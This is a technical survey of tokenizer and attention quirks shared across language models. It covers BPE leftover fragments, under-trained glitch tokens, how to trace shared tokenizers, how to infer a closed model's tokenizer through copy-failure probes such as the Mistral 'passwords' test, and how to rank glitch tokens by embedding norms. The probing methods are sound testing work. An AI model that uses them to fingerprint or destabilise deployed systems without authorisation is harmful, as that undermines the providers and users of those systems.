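# Tokenizer and architecture quirks shared by many language models: finding them, tracing their spread and judging the risk

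## How a language model reads text, and which parts models share

In 2025 a tester asked GPT-5, a language model made by OpenAI, to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", and the model answered with a Malayalam word meaning "people". Copying one word is among the easiest tasks for a language model. The failure was probably caused by the list of text units that GPT-5 shares with several other OpenAI models.

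A component-level quirk is odd behaviour that depends on a reusable part of a model and recurs in other models with the same part. The relevant parts are the tokenizer, which cuts text into units; softmax attention, which combines information from different places in the text; and the positional encoding, which supplies word order. Developers rarely design all of these from scratch. They copy a tokenizer from an older model or use the standard attention function, and their model inherits any faults in that part. But models also share much of their training data, so a failure that two models have in common may come from the data rather than from a shared part. Telling these explanations apart requires some knowledge of what each part does.

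Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. Given the phrase "So long and thanks for", the model in their example assigns a probability to every possible next word, including 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". To produce longer text, a program picks one of these words, appends it to the phrase and runs the model again. The model is usually a decoder-only transformer, which works from left to right, so its prediction after "thanks" can draw only on "So long and thanks". Jurafsky and Martin note that GPT, Claude, Llama and Mistral all have this form.

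### From text to token IDs

A language model predicts tokens, which may be words, word fragments or a few bytes. The tokenizer has a fixed list of tokens, called the vocabulary, and each token has a numeric ID. In English, most tokens are whole words, often with the preceding space attached, so "So long and thanks for" is five tokens. Words in other languages tend to split into more tokens. For example, Jurafsky and Martin count 27 tokens in a 12-word German title.

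Most vocabularies come from byte-pair encoding (BPE), an old compression method that Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, adapted to text. The procedure starts from single characters, counts all adjacent pairs in a body of text, joins the most frequent pair into a new unit, and repeats. Their published code includes a toy corpus of four words: "low" (5 occurrences), "lower" (2), "newest" (6) and "widest" (3). Ten letters and a mark for the end of a word, written · below, make a starting vocabulary of 11 entries. Five merges then give:

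| Merge | Pair joined | Occurrences | New entry | ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e + s | 9 | es | 11 |
| 2 | es + t | 9 | est | 12 |
| 3 | est + · | 9 | est· | 13 |
| 4 | l + o | 7 | lo | 14 |
| 5 | lo + w | 7 | low | 15 |

(In the first round, "s t" and "t ·" also occur nine times, and the code takes the pair that comes up first.) To tokenize a new word, the program splits it into characters and applies the merges in the same order. The word "lowest", which is not in the corpus, becomes low + est·, or IDs 15 and 13. BPE is attractive because a short list of units can cover words that are not on the list.

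The middle of the table shows a drawback of BPE, which keeps tokens even when they no longer occur in the corpus. After the fifth merge, the toy corpus is split into low ·, low e r ·, n e w est· and w i d est·, so "es", "est" and "lo" no longer appear as separate tokens. They were steps toward longer tokens, and they stay in the vocabulary because BPE only adds entries. They can still appear in text unlike the corpus used to build the vocabulary. For example, "toes" is split into t + o + es + ·.

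Sennrich and colleagues noted this in a footnote, with the example "safeguar", a fragment that had been merged into "safeguard" everywhere it occurred in the training text. They found no such fragments in their test data and did not pursue the matter. Vocabularies have since grown much larger. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) reports that GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 entries contains "TheNitrome", left over from the username "TheNitromeFan". The tokenizer of Alibaba's Qwen models contains the four-character Chinese idiom 莫名其妙 ("confusing") as entry 115135. Entry 115134 is the idiom's first three characters, which never stand alone in Chinese.

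Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LiteToken*, from whom the Qwen example comes, also tried to count the leftovers. For each token they computed the ratio

$$R = \frac{F_1}{F_1 + F_2}$$

where F₁ is the number of times the token appears by itself in a tokenized corpus and F₂ the number of times it appears inside longer tokens that grew out of it. In the toy corpus "low" has R = 1 and "lo" has R = 0. A low ratio alone would also catch useful pieces such as the prefix "re", so they kept any token that occurs next to many different neighbours and counted only those with fixed company, such as "includ", which nearly always precedes "e", "ing" or "ed". On a large collection of English web text, between 4% (BLOOM) and 10% (Gemma 3) of the English entries in six widely used tokenizers met both conditions. The figure is soft. It depends on where one sets the cutoffs, which differ between tokenizer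 types, and for the standard type the paper gives the ratio cutoff as 0.15 in one place and 0.25 in another. That leftovers run to thousands of entries per tokenizer seems safe all the same.

Typing errors are one way these fragments can reach a model. Sun and colleagues point out that if "assembly" is misspelt as "asssembly", the tokenizer may emit "ass" and "sembly", and "sembly" rarely appeared in the model's training data. Deleting the fragments is difficult because longer tokens may depend on them. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) show in *GlitchPatch* that a recent Qwen tokenizer builds "Infrastructure" from "rastructure". When they removed the merge that makes "rastructure", the common word split into three pieces.

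A tokenizer always splits a given text the same way, and this split is called the canonical tokenization. Many other sequences of IDs decode to the same text. For example, l + o + w + est· also spells "lowest". The model receives only the IDs, so these sequences are different inputs to it. Two tokenizers with the same vocabulary can also split a text differently. A standard BPE program replays the merges exactly as it learned them, whereas tiktoken, OpenAI's tokenizer library, stores only the resulting tokens. Sun and colleagues explain that tiktoken accepts any merge that produces an existing token.

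Developers normally build the tokenizer before they train the model, using a smaller body of text that may differ from the model's training data. A username that appears often in a forum archive may get its own token, and the developers may then drop the archive from the training data. Land and Bartolo attribute under-trained tokens, vocabulary entries that occur rarely or never in training, to this mismatch. Leftover fragments can also be under-trained, even when the two bodies of text match.

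### From IDs to vectors

The model first uses each ID to look up a row in a large table, the input embedding matrix. Each row is a token's embedding, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers learned in training. For "So long and thanks for", the lookup yields five vectors. These pass through a stack of identical blocks, numbering from 12 to 96 or more according to Jurafsky and Martin. Each block adds information to each vector, partly from the token itself and partly, through attention, from the tokens before it.

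To predict the next token, the model compares the final vector at the position of "for" with a second set of token vectors, the output embeddings, by taking its dot product with each one. This gives one score per vocabulary entry, and the softmax function, explained below, converts the scores into probabilities.

Some models use one matrix for both the input and output embeddings, which are then called tied embeddings. The original transformer in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) tied its embeddings, as do GPT-2 and Gemma. The Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models that Land and Bartolo examined keep two separate matrices. The choice is independent of the tokenizer. According to Sun and colleagues, models in the Qwen family all use one tokenizer, but those with up to 4 billion parameters have tied embeddings and those with 8 billion or more do not.

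Whether a model ties its input and output embeddings matters a great deal for under-trained tokens. Every training step adjusts every output embedding, because the softmax runs over the whole vocabulary. If a token is never the correct next token, these adjustments repeatedly make the model slightly less likely to predict it. An input embedding changes only when its token occurs in the text, unless developers also apply weight decay, a routine shrinking of parameters, to the input embedding matrix. In an untied model, the input embedding of an absent token therefore stays close to its random starting value or, with weight decay, shrinks towards zero. In a tied model, the token's single embedding also receives the output-side adjustments, so under-training leaves a different pattern.

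### Attention and position

Attention is the only step at which one token's vector can influence another's. In each block the model multiplies every vector by three learned matrices and so obtains a query, a key and a value for each token. The dot product of the query of token i with the key of an earlier token j gives a score, and the softmax turns the scores into weights:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(s_{im})}, \qquad s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

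Here q and k are the query and key vectors, and d_k is the number of entries in each, 64 in the original transformer. Without the division by the square root of d_k, vectors with many entries would tend to produce very large scores, which Vaswani and colleagues suspected would stall training. The sum runs only up to token i, which keeps the model left-to-right. In practice, the program sets the scores of all later tokens to minus infinity, so their weights are zero. The new information for token i is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. A block performs this computation several times in parallel, using different matrices for each attention head.

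Attention weights depend only on the differences between scores. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and so do scores of −8, −9 and −10. The weights must sum to one, so a head cannot give all the earlier tokens zero weight, even when none of them is relevant. In many models, much of the attention then goes to the first token, which is called an attention sink.

The attention formula has no term for token order. If "So" and "thanks" are swapped in the example phrase, a single attention layer computes the same result at "for", because it adds up the same values with the same weights. *Self-Attention with Relative Position Representations* (2018) describes the transformer without position information as "entirely invariant to sequence ordering", which is slightly too strong for decoder-only models. In those models a token cannot draw on later tokens, so the second token's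 vector can contain information from the first but never the reverse, and deeper layers can use this indirect hint of order. Most designs also supply the position directly.

Positional encoding gives the model information about each token's position. Vaswani and colleagues added to each input embedding a pattern of sine and cosine values that depends only on the position, with wavelengths from about 6 to about 63,000 tokens. They also tried a learned vector for each position, which did nearly as well, but chose the sine and cosine pattern because they hoped it might work on texts longer than any in training. Many current models instead use rotary positional encoding (RoPE), which rotates parts of the queries and keys by an angle proportional to position.

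### A test for component-level quirks

If a quirk belongs to a component, it should persist when the training changes but the component stays the same, and disappear when the component changes but the training stays the same. Persistence alone is weak evidence, because two models that share a tokenizer may also have trained on many of the same web pages. If a quirk disappears in a model with a new tokenizer, the cause may be the new training data that usually comes with it.

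Tokenizers offer the most evidence about persistence because so many models reuse them. A tokenizer determines which entries can go wrong, but which of them do depends on the model's training data. GPT-NeoX, Pythia and OLMo, all open models, share a tokenizer, and Land and Bartolo confirmed that the fragment "FFIRMED" is under-trained in all three, meaning that the model gave it a probability below 1% when prompted to repeat it. Of the tokenizer's 993 most suspicious entries, however, only 10 failed this test in GPT-NeoX, whose developers had built the tokenizer on the model's own training data, while 178 failed in OLMo, whose developers reused the tokenizer but trained on different data. GPT-2's tokenizer shows the same pattern. Of 999 candidates, 67 failed in GPT-2 XL, against 103 in Microsoft's Phi-2 and 200 in GPT-J, two independent models that reuse the tokenizer. "SolidGoldMagikarp",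 the most famous of these tokens, failed in both later models but not in GPT-2. Part of the gap may come from how Land and Bartolo selected the candidates, which they had to do differently for GPT-2 because it has tied embeddings and the other two models do not.

Testing the other half would ideally involve two models trained alike with different tokenizers. An easier substitute is to alter the tokenizer of a finished model. Tang and colleagues deleted the merges behind all known glitch tokens, the tokens on which a model fails simple tasks, without changing the model's parameters. About 37% of the failures disappeared in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and about 41% in Qwen3.8-27B, so the tokenizer clearly contributed to those failures. The remaining failures are harder to interpret, because Tang and colleagues count a token as a glitch if the model fails to repeat it, spell it or give its length,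 and a model can miscount the letters of even a common word. The change also caused failures on 10% and 6% of the normal tokens, respectively, because the new splits were as unfamiliar to the finished models as the old glitch tokens had been. A model trained with the altered tokenizer from the start would have had practice with these splits, so the experiment only roughly approximates the ideal test.

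Attention and positional encoding are even harder to test. A developer who replaces either in a finished model usually has to train it further, and a clean comparison requires training from scratch, which few people can afford except at small sizes. Most real quirks therefore pass the test only in part, and each has to be checked against both halves separately. The result matters in practice because if the component is mainly responsible for a quirk, the name of the tokenizer or encoding is already a warning, but if training is mainly responsible, only a test on the model itself will show whether it has the quirk.

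## Tracing which components a model shares with others

A tester first establishes which parts a model shares with models whose quirks are already known. Saying that two models "use the same tokenizer" can mean different things, and not all of them let the tester apply findings from one model to the other.

The closest form of sharing is an identical tokenizer file. GPT-J and Phi-2 reuse GPT-2's vocabulary and merges, so a suspicious token ID in one of these models stands for the same text in the others. Their vocabulary sizes differ slightly, and Land and Bartolo list 38 more entries for Phi-2 than for GPT-2, and 143 more for GPT-J. The extra entries are padding and manually added tokens, which come after the learned entries and so don't change their IDs.

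Some developers copy a tokenizer and add tokens to it. For Llama 3, Meta took cl100k, the tokenizer of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and added about 28,000 tokens. The inherited tokens may be faulty in the new model too, and the added tokens bring new faults. Land and Bartolo found that "krvldkf", one of the tokens Meta added, is under-trained in Llama 3.

Models are more loosely related when their tokenizers use the same algorithm but were trained on different data. GPT-NeoX's tokenizer uses BPE and has the same vocabulary size as GPT-2's, but its developers trained it on their own dataset, the Pile. Any vocabulary built this way will contain leftover fragments, though not the same ones, so a tester knows what type of fault to look for but has no existing list of fragments to check.

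Models usually share only the mathematical form of attention and positional encoding. They all use the same softmax formula, but each model learns its own query and key matrices. Although the formula may make a quirk likely, a tester cannot infer from it how strong the quirk is in a given model.

### Comparing two open models

Developers who release a model's weights normally also release its tokenizer, in a file that holds the vocabulary, the merge list, the manually added tokens and the rule for cutting text into chunks before merging. The quickest way to check whether two models share a tokenizer is to compare the checksums of their tokenizer files. If the checksums match, the tokenizers are identical, but tokenizers with different checksums may still be almost the same, because a single extra control token changes the checksum.

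The next step is to compare the contents, for which Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, use three measures. Coverage is the share of one vocabulary's entries that also occur in the other:

$$S_{A \to B} = \frac{|V_A \cap V_B|}{|V_A|}$$

ID agreement is the share of vocabulary entries found in both tokenizers that have the same ID number in each. Boundary agreement is the share of test texts that both tokenizers split at exactly the same places.

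Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, two generations of Alibaba's open models, show why one measure is not enough. *Beyond Token Alignment* (2026), a paper on training one model to imitate another that has a different tokenizer, counts 151,669 entries in the older vocabulary, 248,077 in the newer one and 131,612 in both. Coverage depends on the direction:

$$\frac{131{,}612}{151{,}669} = 86.8\% \qquad\qquad \frac{131{,}612}{248{,}077} = 53.1\%$$

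The first figure is below 100% because 20,057 old entries have no match in Qwen3.5, so Qwen3.5 did not simply extend the old vocabulary. The numbering also changed. For example, "apple" is a single token in both vocabularies but has different IDs. A full stop followed by two line breaks is one token in Qwen3 (ID 382) and two in Qwen3.5 (IDs 13 and 271). A list of faulty IDs compiled on Qwen3 is therefore useless for Qwen3.5, but the same list written as text would still be a reasonable place to start because most of the strings are in both vocabularies.

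High coverage does not prove descent, because vocabularies can resemble each other through a common ancestor or merely because their developers collected similar text. *Beyond Token Alignment* reports that 94.2% of the vocabulary entries of GLM-Z1, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, also occur in Qwen3.5. The share is lower for Qwen3, even though it comes from the same company as Qwen3.5.

Some papers report the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of entries two vocabularies share divided by the number that occur in either. For the two Qwen models it is 49.1%. Differences in size lower the score, so a vocabulary wholly contained in one twice as large scores only 50%. The measure can still identify close relatives of similar size. Churchill and Skiena (2026), in *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages*, compared ten vocabularies this way, and those of GPT-3.5/4,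 Llama 3 and OLMo 2 formed a clear cluster.

Differences in notation can distort any of these counts. Llama 2's files mark a leading space with one character and Llama 3's with another, so a naive comparison treats " the" as two different tokens. Churchill and Skiena removed such markers before counting. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) reports that 24,184 of Llama 2's 32,000 tokens occur in a Mistral vocabulary but only 9,651 in Llama 3's. Llama 2's vocabulary is probably closer to Mistral's than to Llama 3's, but the markers may account for part of the gap.

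ID agreement is stronger evidence than coverage because two independently trained vocabularies are unlikely to assign the same IDs to thousands of entries. *Reverse-Engineering the OpenAI's GPT-5 Tokenizer* (Yesilyurt, 2026) explains that a token's ID in OpenAI's tokenizer files is also its merge priority, with low numbers first, so matching IDs in these files also indicate matching merge priorities. If a developer appends new entries to such a file, the tokenizer applies the old merges before the new ones, and most text splits as before. For tokenizers that store merges separately, the tester has to compare the merge lists.

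Two tokenizers can give all their shared tokens the same IDs and still split text differently. Nayeem and Rafiei found that StableLM2, from the British company Stability AI, keeps all 100,256 of GPT-4's ordinary tokens at the same IDs. The two tokenizers split all 3,626 words on a list of British and American variants identically, but they agreed on only about 81% of longer passages. The likely reason is that StableLM2's developers made its tokenizer split numbers into digits, a change Land and Bartolo describe. One number is enough to make a whole passage count as a mismatch. Llama 3.3 agreed with GPT-4 on more than 99.8% of the passages despite its thousands of additional entries. GPT-4o, made by the same company as GPT-4, agreed on 40% of one set of passages and 29% of another. Testers should therefore run both tokenizers on the kind of text the model will receive.

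### The main tokenizer lines

Most of the well-documented reuse goes back to a handful of vocabularies.

| Line | Approximate size | Used with little or no change | Extended |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,000 | GPT-J, Phi-2 | |
| GPT-NeoX | 50,000 | Pythia, OLMo v1.7 | |
| Mistral 7B | 32,000 | Mixtral 8x7B | Rakuten 7B (48,000) |
| cl100k | 100,000 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, StableLM2, OLMo 2 | Llama 3 (128,000), Qwen1.5 to Qwen3 (152,000) |
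| o200k | 200,000 | GPT-4o, o1, o3, GPT-5, gpt-oss | |

A model's name doesn't reliably indicate its place in this table, because a model family can change tokenizers between versions. OLMo, for example, switched from GPT-NeoX's line to cl100k. Sun and colleagues report that the Qwen family has a single tokenizer, which fits models up to Qwen3 but not the later ones.

OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss uses a variant of the o200k tokenizer called o200k_harmony. Yesilyurt reports that this variant has the same 199,998 ordinary tokens as the base version and splits ordinary text identically, but has about a thousand more control tokens. Yesilyurt gives inconsistent counts of the control tokens and advises readers to check them in OpenAI's code. The two variants are therefore the same component only for ordinary text.

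Developers of newer open models have mostly moved to larger vocabularies of their own. Tang and colleagues give 248,320 entries for both Qwen3.6 and Qwen3.8 and treat them as one tokenizer family. *Beyond Token Alignment* gives 248,077 for Qwen3.6 because it leaves out padding, a difference that could easily be mistaken for a change of tokenizer. Google's Gemma 4 has 262,144 entries, about as many as Gemma 3, whereas the first Gemma had 256,000. DeepSeek-V3 has its own BPE vocabulary of about 128,000 entries, and Tang and colleagues give 129,280 for DeepSeek-VL2.

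The origins of GLM's and Kimi's vocabularies are less clear. GLM's developers have described merging cl100k's tokens with newly learned Chinese and multilingual ones, which would explain much of the overlap with Qwen. GLM-Z1 has 151,343 entries and GLM-4.7-Flash has 154,880, so GLM's vocabulary has probably changed little between them, though similar sizes are weak evidence. Kimi-K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 163,840 entries, and 74% of them also occur in Qwen3.6. Without knowing how many of these shared entries have the same ID in both models, we can't tell whether one vocabulary descends from the other.

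Mistral has used at least two tokenizers. Its early models use a vocabulary of 32,000 entries. Mistral-Small-24B uses one of 131,000, and Nayeem and Rafiei assign it to a separate family called Tekken. The tokenizer of Mistral Large 4 therefore needs to be checked separately.

### Attention and positional designs

A model's configuration file contains its attention and position settings. The most important are the number of query heads and key-value heads, any sliding window, the RoPE base and the maximum context length. A sliding window limits each token's attention to the most recent part of the text. RoPE rotates different pairs of coordinates at different speeds, and a larger base makes the slowest pairs rotate more slowly.

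The table gives the values in the configuration files of six open models released in 2024 and 2025. Their successors may differ.

| Model | Attention | RoPE base | Maximum context (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Full softmax attention in every layer | 500,000 | 131,072 |
| Qwen3-8B | Full softmax attention in every layer | 1,000,000 | 40,960 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Five layers with a 1,024-token window for each full layer | 10,000 (window), 1,000,000 (full) | 131,072 |
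| DeepSeek-V3 | Full softmax attention, with keys and values rebuilt from a compressed vector | 10,000 | 163,840 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Alternating 128-token window and full layers, with a learned sink | 150,000 | 131,072 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | Three linear-attention layers for each layer of gated softmax attention | 10,000,000 | 262,144 |

All six models use RoPE, but their bases differ by up to a factor of 1,000, and Qwen3-Next applies the rotation to only a quarter of each head's coordinates. A position where one model fails may therefore not cause failures in another. Three quarters of Qwen3-Next's layers also do not use softmax, so they have no weights that must sum to one, and the usual explanation for attention sinks does not apply to them directly.

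The maximum context length can also be misleading. DeepSeek-V3's file lists an original length of 4,096 tokens and a scaling factor of 40, which multiply to the 163,840 in the table. The developers stretched the position encoding after the first stage of training. A tester needs the original length and the scaling method as well as the advertised maximum.

### Inferring a closed model's tokenizer

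The tokenizers of closed models are only partly documented. Yesilyurt's list of OpenAI tokenizers, from February 2026, ends with GPT-5 and does not identify GPT-6's tokenizer. Anthropic released a tokenizer for Claude 2 with a note that it is not accurate for Claude 3. Nayeem and Rafiei label Gemma 3's vocabulary "Gemma/Gemini-family", which makes Gemma's files a sensible first guess for Google's closed Gemini models. Testers should treat the exact tokenizers of GPT-6 and the current Claude and Gemini models as undisclosed.

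Copying errors can help identify which vocabulary a closed model uses. A model can usually repeat an odd string that its tokenizer splits into several familiar pieces, but often fails if the string is one under-trained token. Suppose a string is a single under-trained token in one known vocabulary and several ordinary tokens in the others. If a closed model fails to copy it, that vocabulary is the leading candidate.

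Land and Bartolo tried this on models that Mistral offered only through its API. They asked each model to reformat a Python list of "passwords" with one per line, copying each exactly. The list mixed strings that are under-trained in Llama 2, such as "Mediabestanden" and "Portály", with others from Mistral's open models. Most entries began with a label such as "llama2:" to separate the token from the quotation mark, because models often drop a leading space after a quotation mark even when the token is normal. Mistral's "medium" model could not repeat the Llama 2 strings. The "large" model failed on strings from Mistral's own open models, and in similar tests it sometimes produced control tokens that later appeared in another Mistral model's tokenizer.

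The probe result for Mistral's "medium" is good evidence that the model used Llama 2's vocabulary. It does not by itself show that Mistral built the model from Llama 2's weights, since a model trained from scratch with the same tokenizer could fail on the same strings. The other evidence that Mistral used those weights is a leaked early version, known as "miqu", which had already pointed to Llama 2 70B.

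A failure often identifies a family of related tokenizers rather than a single one. The token " ForCanBeConverted", for example, is under-trained in Qwen1.5, StableLM2 and Llama 3, which all inherited it from cl100k. To tell them apart, a tester needs strings that were added to the cl100k vocabulary, such as "krvldkf" for Llama 3 or the archaic Chinese characters that Alibaba added for Qwen.

Successful copying is much weaker evidence about a model's tokenizer than failed copying. Land and Bartolo confirmed only 32 under-trained tokens in Llama 2 70B, so there are few strings to test, and a model with the same tokenizer may have learned them from different training data. They also found that Claude 2.1 failed to repeat some fragments from the Claude 2 vocabulary, while the Claude 3 models repeated all of them. A new tokenizer, which Anthropic's note suggests, would explain this, but so would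 better training.

Copying failures also need controls, because a model may alter a string for reasons unrelated to its tokenizer. One control is a nearly identical string that the tokenizer splits differently. Tang and colleagues give the example of "fortawesome", a glitch token, and "fort awesome", which consists of normal tokens. A second control is to give the same strings to a model with a different tokenizer, to check whether the strings themselves are hard to copy.

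Testers can also compare token counts, which doesn't depend on finding faults, if the API reports how many tokens a prompt used. Churchill and Skiena measured how many tokens each tokenizer needs for a sentence relative to its English translation. OLMo 2 and GPT-3.5/4 have the same ratio, to two decimals, in every language for which the paper gives both figures, including 4.83 for Hindi and 8.44 for Telugu. Llama 3 matches them on Telugu but has a ratio of only 2.56 for Hindi, presumably because the tokens Meta added include Hindi words. After subtracting the fixed number of tokens the chat format adds, a tester can rule out most candidates with a few sentences in well-chosen languages.

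## Finding glitch tokens in a vocabulary

Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins found the best-known glitch tokens by accident. Early in 2023 they were sorting the token embeddings of GPT models into clusters, and the same odd strings kept appearing near the clusters' centres. One was " SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username. When they asked OpenAI's models to repeat it, a typical answer was "distribute". Their blog post, *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, made asking a model to repeat a token the standard test for glitch tokens.

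Most later searches also have two stages. They pick out suspicious tokens by measuring something inside the model, then ask the model to repeat them. They differ in what they measure and in how badly the model must fail before a token counts as a glitch, so the published share of glitch tokens ranges from about 0.1% to almost 20% of a vocabulary.

For a quick check, a tester can start with garak, an open-source security scanner that includes a probe asking a model to repeat known glitch tokens, among them " SolidGoldMagikarp" and " TheNitromeFan". But those two come from GPT-2's vocabulary, and each new vocabulary needs its own search.

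### Where under-trained tokens come from

Few developers publish the text used to train their tokenizers, so outsiders can seldom trace the mismatch between tokenizer data and model data that leaves a token under-trained. StarCoder2, a family of code models from the open BigCode project, is an exception, and Land and Bartolo traced several of its odd tokens to single files. Several long tokens come from a file that demonstrates how long a Java variable name can be by repeating the "Lorem ipsum" filler text without spaces. Swiss German tokens such as "Ostschwizertütsch" come from a file of solutions to a Wordle game, sorted by dialect, and "BjKPZFq" comes from a document full of encoded data.

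BPE can create a token from text that appears in only one document, because it counts how often two units occur side by side, not how many documents contain them. A pair that occurs 10,000 times in one document ranks as high as a pair that occurs once in each of 10,000 documents. If the model's training text leaves out that one document, the model may see no examples of the token. Land and Bartolo suggest capping how much a single document can add to a pair's count, but they did not test the idea.

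Differences in text cleaning also leave tokens under-trained. The Yi 9B model has tokens such as "nConsequently" and "nInterestingly", probably because a faulty script turned line breaks into the letter "n" in the tokenizer's data. In GPT-2, every ASCII control character except the line break looks untrained, including the tab. Most of the under-trained tokens in Mistral's early vocabulary are runs of punctuation that end in a carriage return. Windows files have this character at the end of each line, and a cleaning script can easily remove it.

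The rule for cutting text into chunks can also make a token rare. OpenAI's cl100k tokenizer lets a token begin with a punctuation mark, which is how "$PostalCodesNL" became one token. The same text may split differently after a space or another symbol, so the model sees the token in only a few contexts.

Leftover BPE fragments add to the list in many languages, and they can occur without such a mismatch. Llama 2's vocabulary contains " gepublic", from the Dutch word "gepubliceerd" ("published"). Rakuten 7B, a Japanese extension of Mistral 7B, has a token for the last four characters of 早稲田大学 (Waseda University).

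### Ranking tokens by their embeddings

Land and Bartolo first remove the tokens that a prompt cannot test. They decode each token to text and tokenize the text again. If this does not produce the original ID, the token is unreachable and they set it aside, along with tokens that hold only part of a character's bytes. They then rank the rest by how under-trained their embeddings look.

For untied models, the ranking relies on the shrinkage that weight decay causes in the input embeddings of absent tokens. With learning rate η and decay coefficient λ, standard weight decay multiplies such an embedding by 1 − ηλ at each step. After T steps without the token, its norm is

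$$\|e_T\| = (1-\eta\lambda)^T\,\|e_0\| \approx e^{-\eta\lambda T}\,\|e_0\|$$

With η = 0.0003, λ = 0.1 and T = 100,000, the exponent is −3, and about 5% of the original norm is left. Developers usually lower the learning rate during training, which slows the shrinkage. If its average is half the peak value, about 22% remains. Embeddings of common tokens shrink too, but the text keeps pushing them back to a useful size. For an untied model the indicator is therefore just the norm of each row of the input embedding matrix,

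$$s_i = \|E_{\mathrm{in},i}\|$$

and the rows with the smallest norms are the most suspicious.

Interpreting these norms requires knowing how the developers applied weight decay. The training software for GPT-NeoX and Pythia applied it only to the weights in use at each step, so the rows of absent tokens did not shrink to near zero, but their low starting norms still identified them well. The first version of OLMo had no weight decay, and Land and Bartolo had to use the output embeddings instead. A small norm is also only a sign that a token is rare, and some spam phrases in OpenAI's gpt-oss have unusually large norms.

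In a model with tied embeddings, the output-side adjustments make absent tokens drift together instead of simply shrinking. Suppose the model's final vector is h and it gives token i the probability p_i. If token i is not the correct next token, plain gradient descent changes its output embedding by

$$\Delta e_i = -\eta\, p_i\, h$$

A token that is never correct receives only updates of this kind. All such tokens move away from the same vectors h, and their embeddings come to point in a similar direction. To find that direction, Land and Bartolo average the output embeddings of a set R of tokens that they know to be unused:

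$$u_{\mathrm{ref}} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i\in R} E_{\mathrm{out},i}$$

They then calculate the cosine distance between every token's row and this average:

$$d_i = 1 - \frac{E_{\mathrm{out},i}\cdot u_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\|E_{\mathrm{out},i}\|\,\|u_{\mathrm{ref}}\|}$$

The distance is 0 if the two vectors point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite. A token with a low distance may be a glitch token.

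The tester has to choose the reference tokens by hand. Good candidates are placeholders that the developers reserved for later, matrix rows beyond the end of the vocabulary, and the byte values 245 to 255, which valid UTF-8 text never contains. A token's name is not enough to show that it was unused in training. Land and Bartolo often found that a token for masked text, which they expected to be unused, had occurred in training, probably because programming guides mention it.

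They also tried two refinements because the rows of Gemma's embedding matrix resemble one another. Subtracting the average row before measuring the distance raised the number of confirmed tokens in Gemma 2B from 3,161 to 3,310, while removing the main shared direction lowered it to 2,889. On the other models, the refinements made little difference or slightly reduced the count, so the simple formula is a reasonable default.

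### Confirming the candidates

An unusual embedding doesn't prove that the model mishandles the token. Land and Bartolo therefore prompt the model with the most suspicious 2% of the tokens they have ranked. They use three prompts, written so that even a model without chat training should produce the token:

- a long series of identical trials in which a device echoes the token, with the last echo missing
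- a dialogue in which an assistant explains what words mean and begins each answer with the word itself
- the token printed many times in a row, for the model to continue

For each prompt the model generates three tokens. Land and Bartolo record the probability of the candidate at each of these positions and keep the highest of the nine values. They confirm a token as under-trained if

$$\max_{k\le 3}\ \max_{j\le 3}\ P(t \mid \text{prompt } k,\ \text{position } j) < 0.01$$

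The method deliberately confirms only severe cases. A token passes as normal if its probability reaches 1% even once, although a model that gives the right token a probability of 5% will nearly always write something else.

Asking a model to repeat a token can still wrongly confirm it as a glitch token. Some models are so biased toward English that they translate a foreign word instead of copying it. The test can also fail on tokens that occur only in inputs. In AI21's Jamba model, the token that marks the start of a text is common in training, yet the model never gave it a probability above about 10⁻⁸ because it was never trained to predict it. The input norm correctly shows that this token is well trained.

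Land and Bartolo typically confirmed between 5% and 50% of the candidates, or 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary. The extremes were 6 of 1,280 candidates in Jamba and 2,450 of 2,966 (83%) in Qwen1.5 32B. Because they test only 2% of the tokens, they can't confirm more than 2% of the vocabulary. With so many candidates confirmed, the Qwen model probably has many more under-trained tokens beyond the cutoff. A tester who sees such a high rate should continue down the ranking until confirmations become rare.

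OLMo v1.7 gave Land and Bartolo a way to check the ranking, because its training text is public. They counted how often each token occurs in the first pass through that text and found that the indicators followed the counts closely, from absent tokens to the most common ones. They also ran the prompts on all 49,575 testable tokens, of which 191 met the 1% criterion. Testing only the 993 with the smallest input norms found 175, or 92% of them, with one fiftieth of the prompts. (The paper's main table has 178 instead of 175. That matches the appendix's count for the cosine distance with the average row subtracted, so the table probably used a different indicator.)

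This is good evidence for the ranking, but OLMo v1.7 is a favourable case because it was trained with weight decay on its embeddings and its absent tokens have norms near zero. The full run and the short one also used the same prompts, so comparing them cannot reveal tokens that the prompts miss.

### Searching by clusters, activations and uncertainty

Other groups have looked for glitch tokens that a norm ranking would miss. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, built on Rumbelow and Watkins's observation that glitch tokens lie close together. Their tool, GlitchHunter, links each token to its neighbours in embedding space, divides the network into clusters and tests tokens from each one. It then repeats the clustering on the suspicious groups. This method will tend to miss a glitch token whose neighbours are all normal.

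Li and colleagues report that GlitchHunter has an average recall of 63%, meaning that it finds 63% of all glitch tokens. *GlitchProber* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024), which shares several authors with that paper, reports a recall of only 27% for GlitchHunter on five models. The choice of models and the definition of a glitch may explain part of the difference, but GlitchHunter could still miss most of the glitch tokens in a new model.

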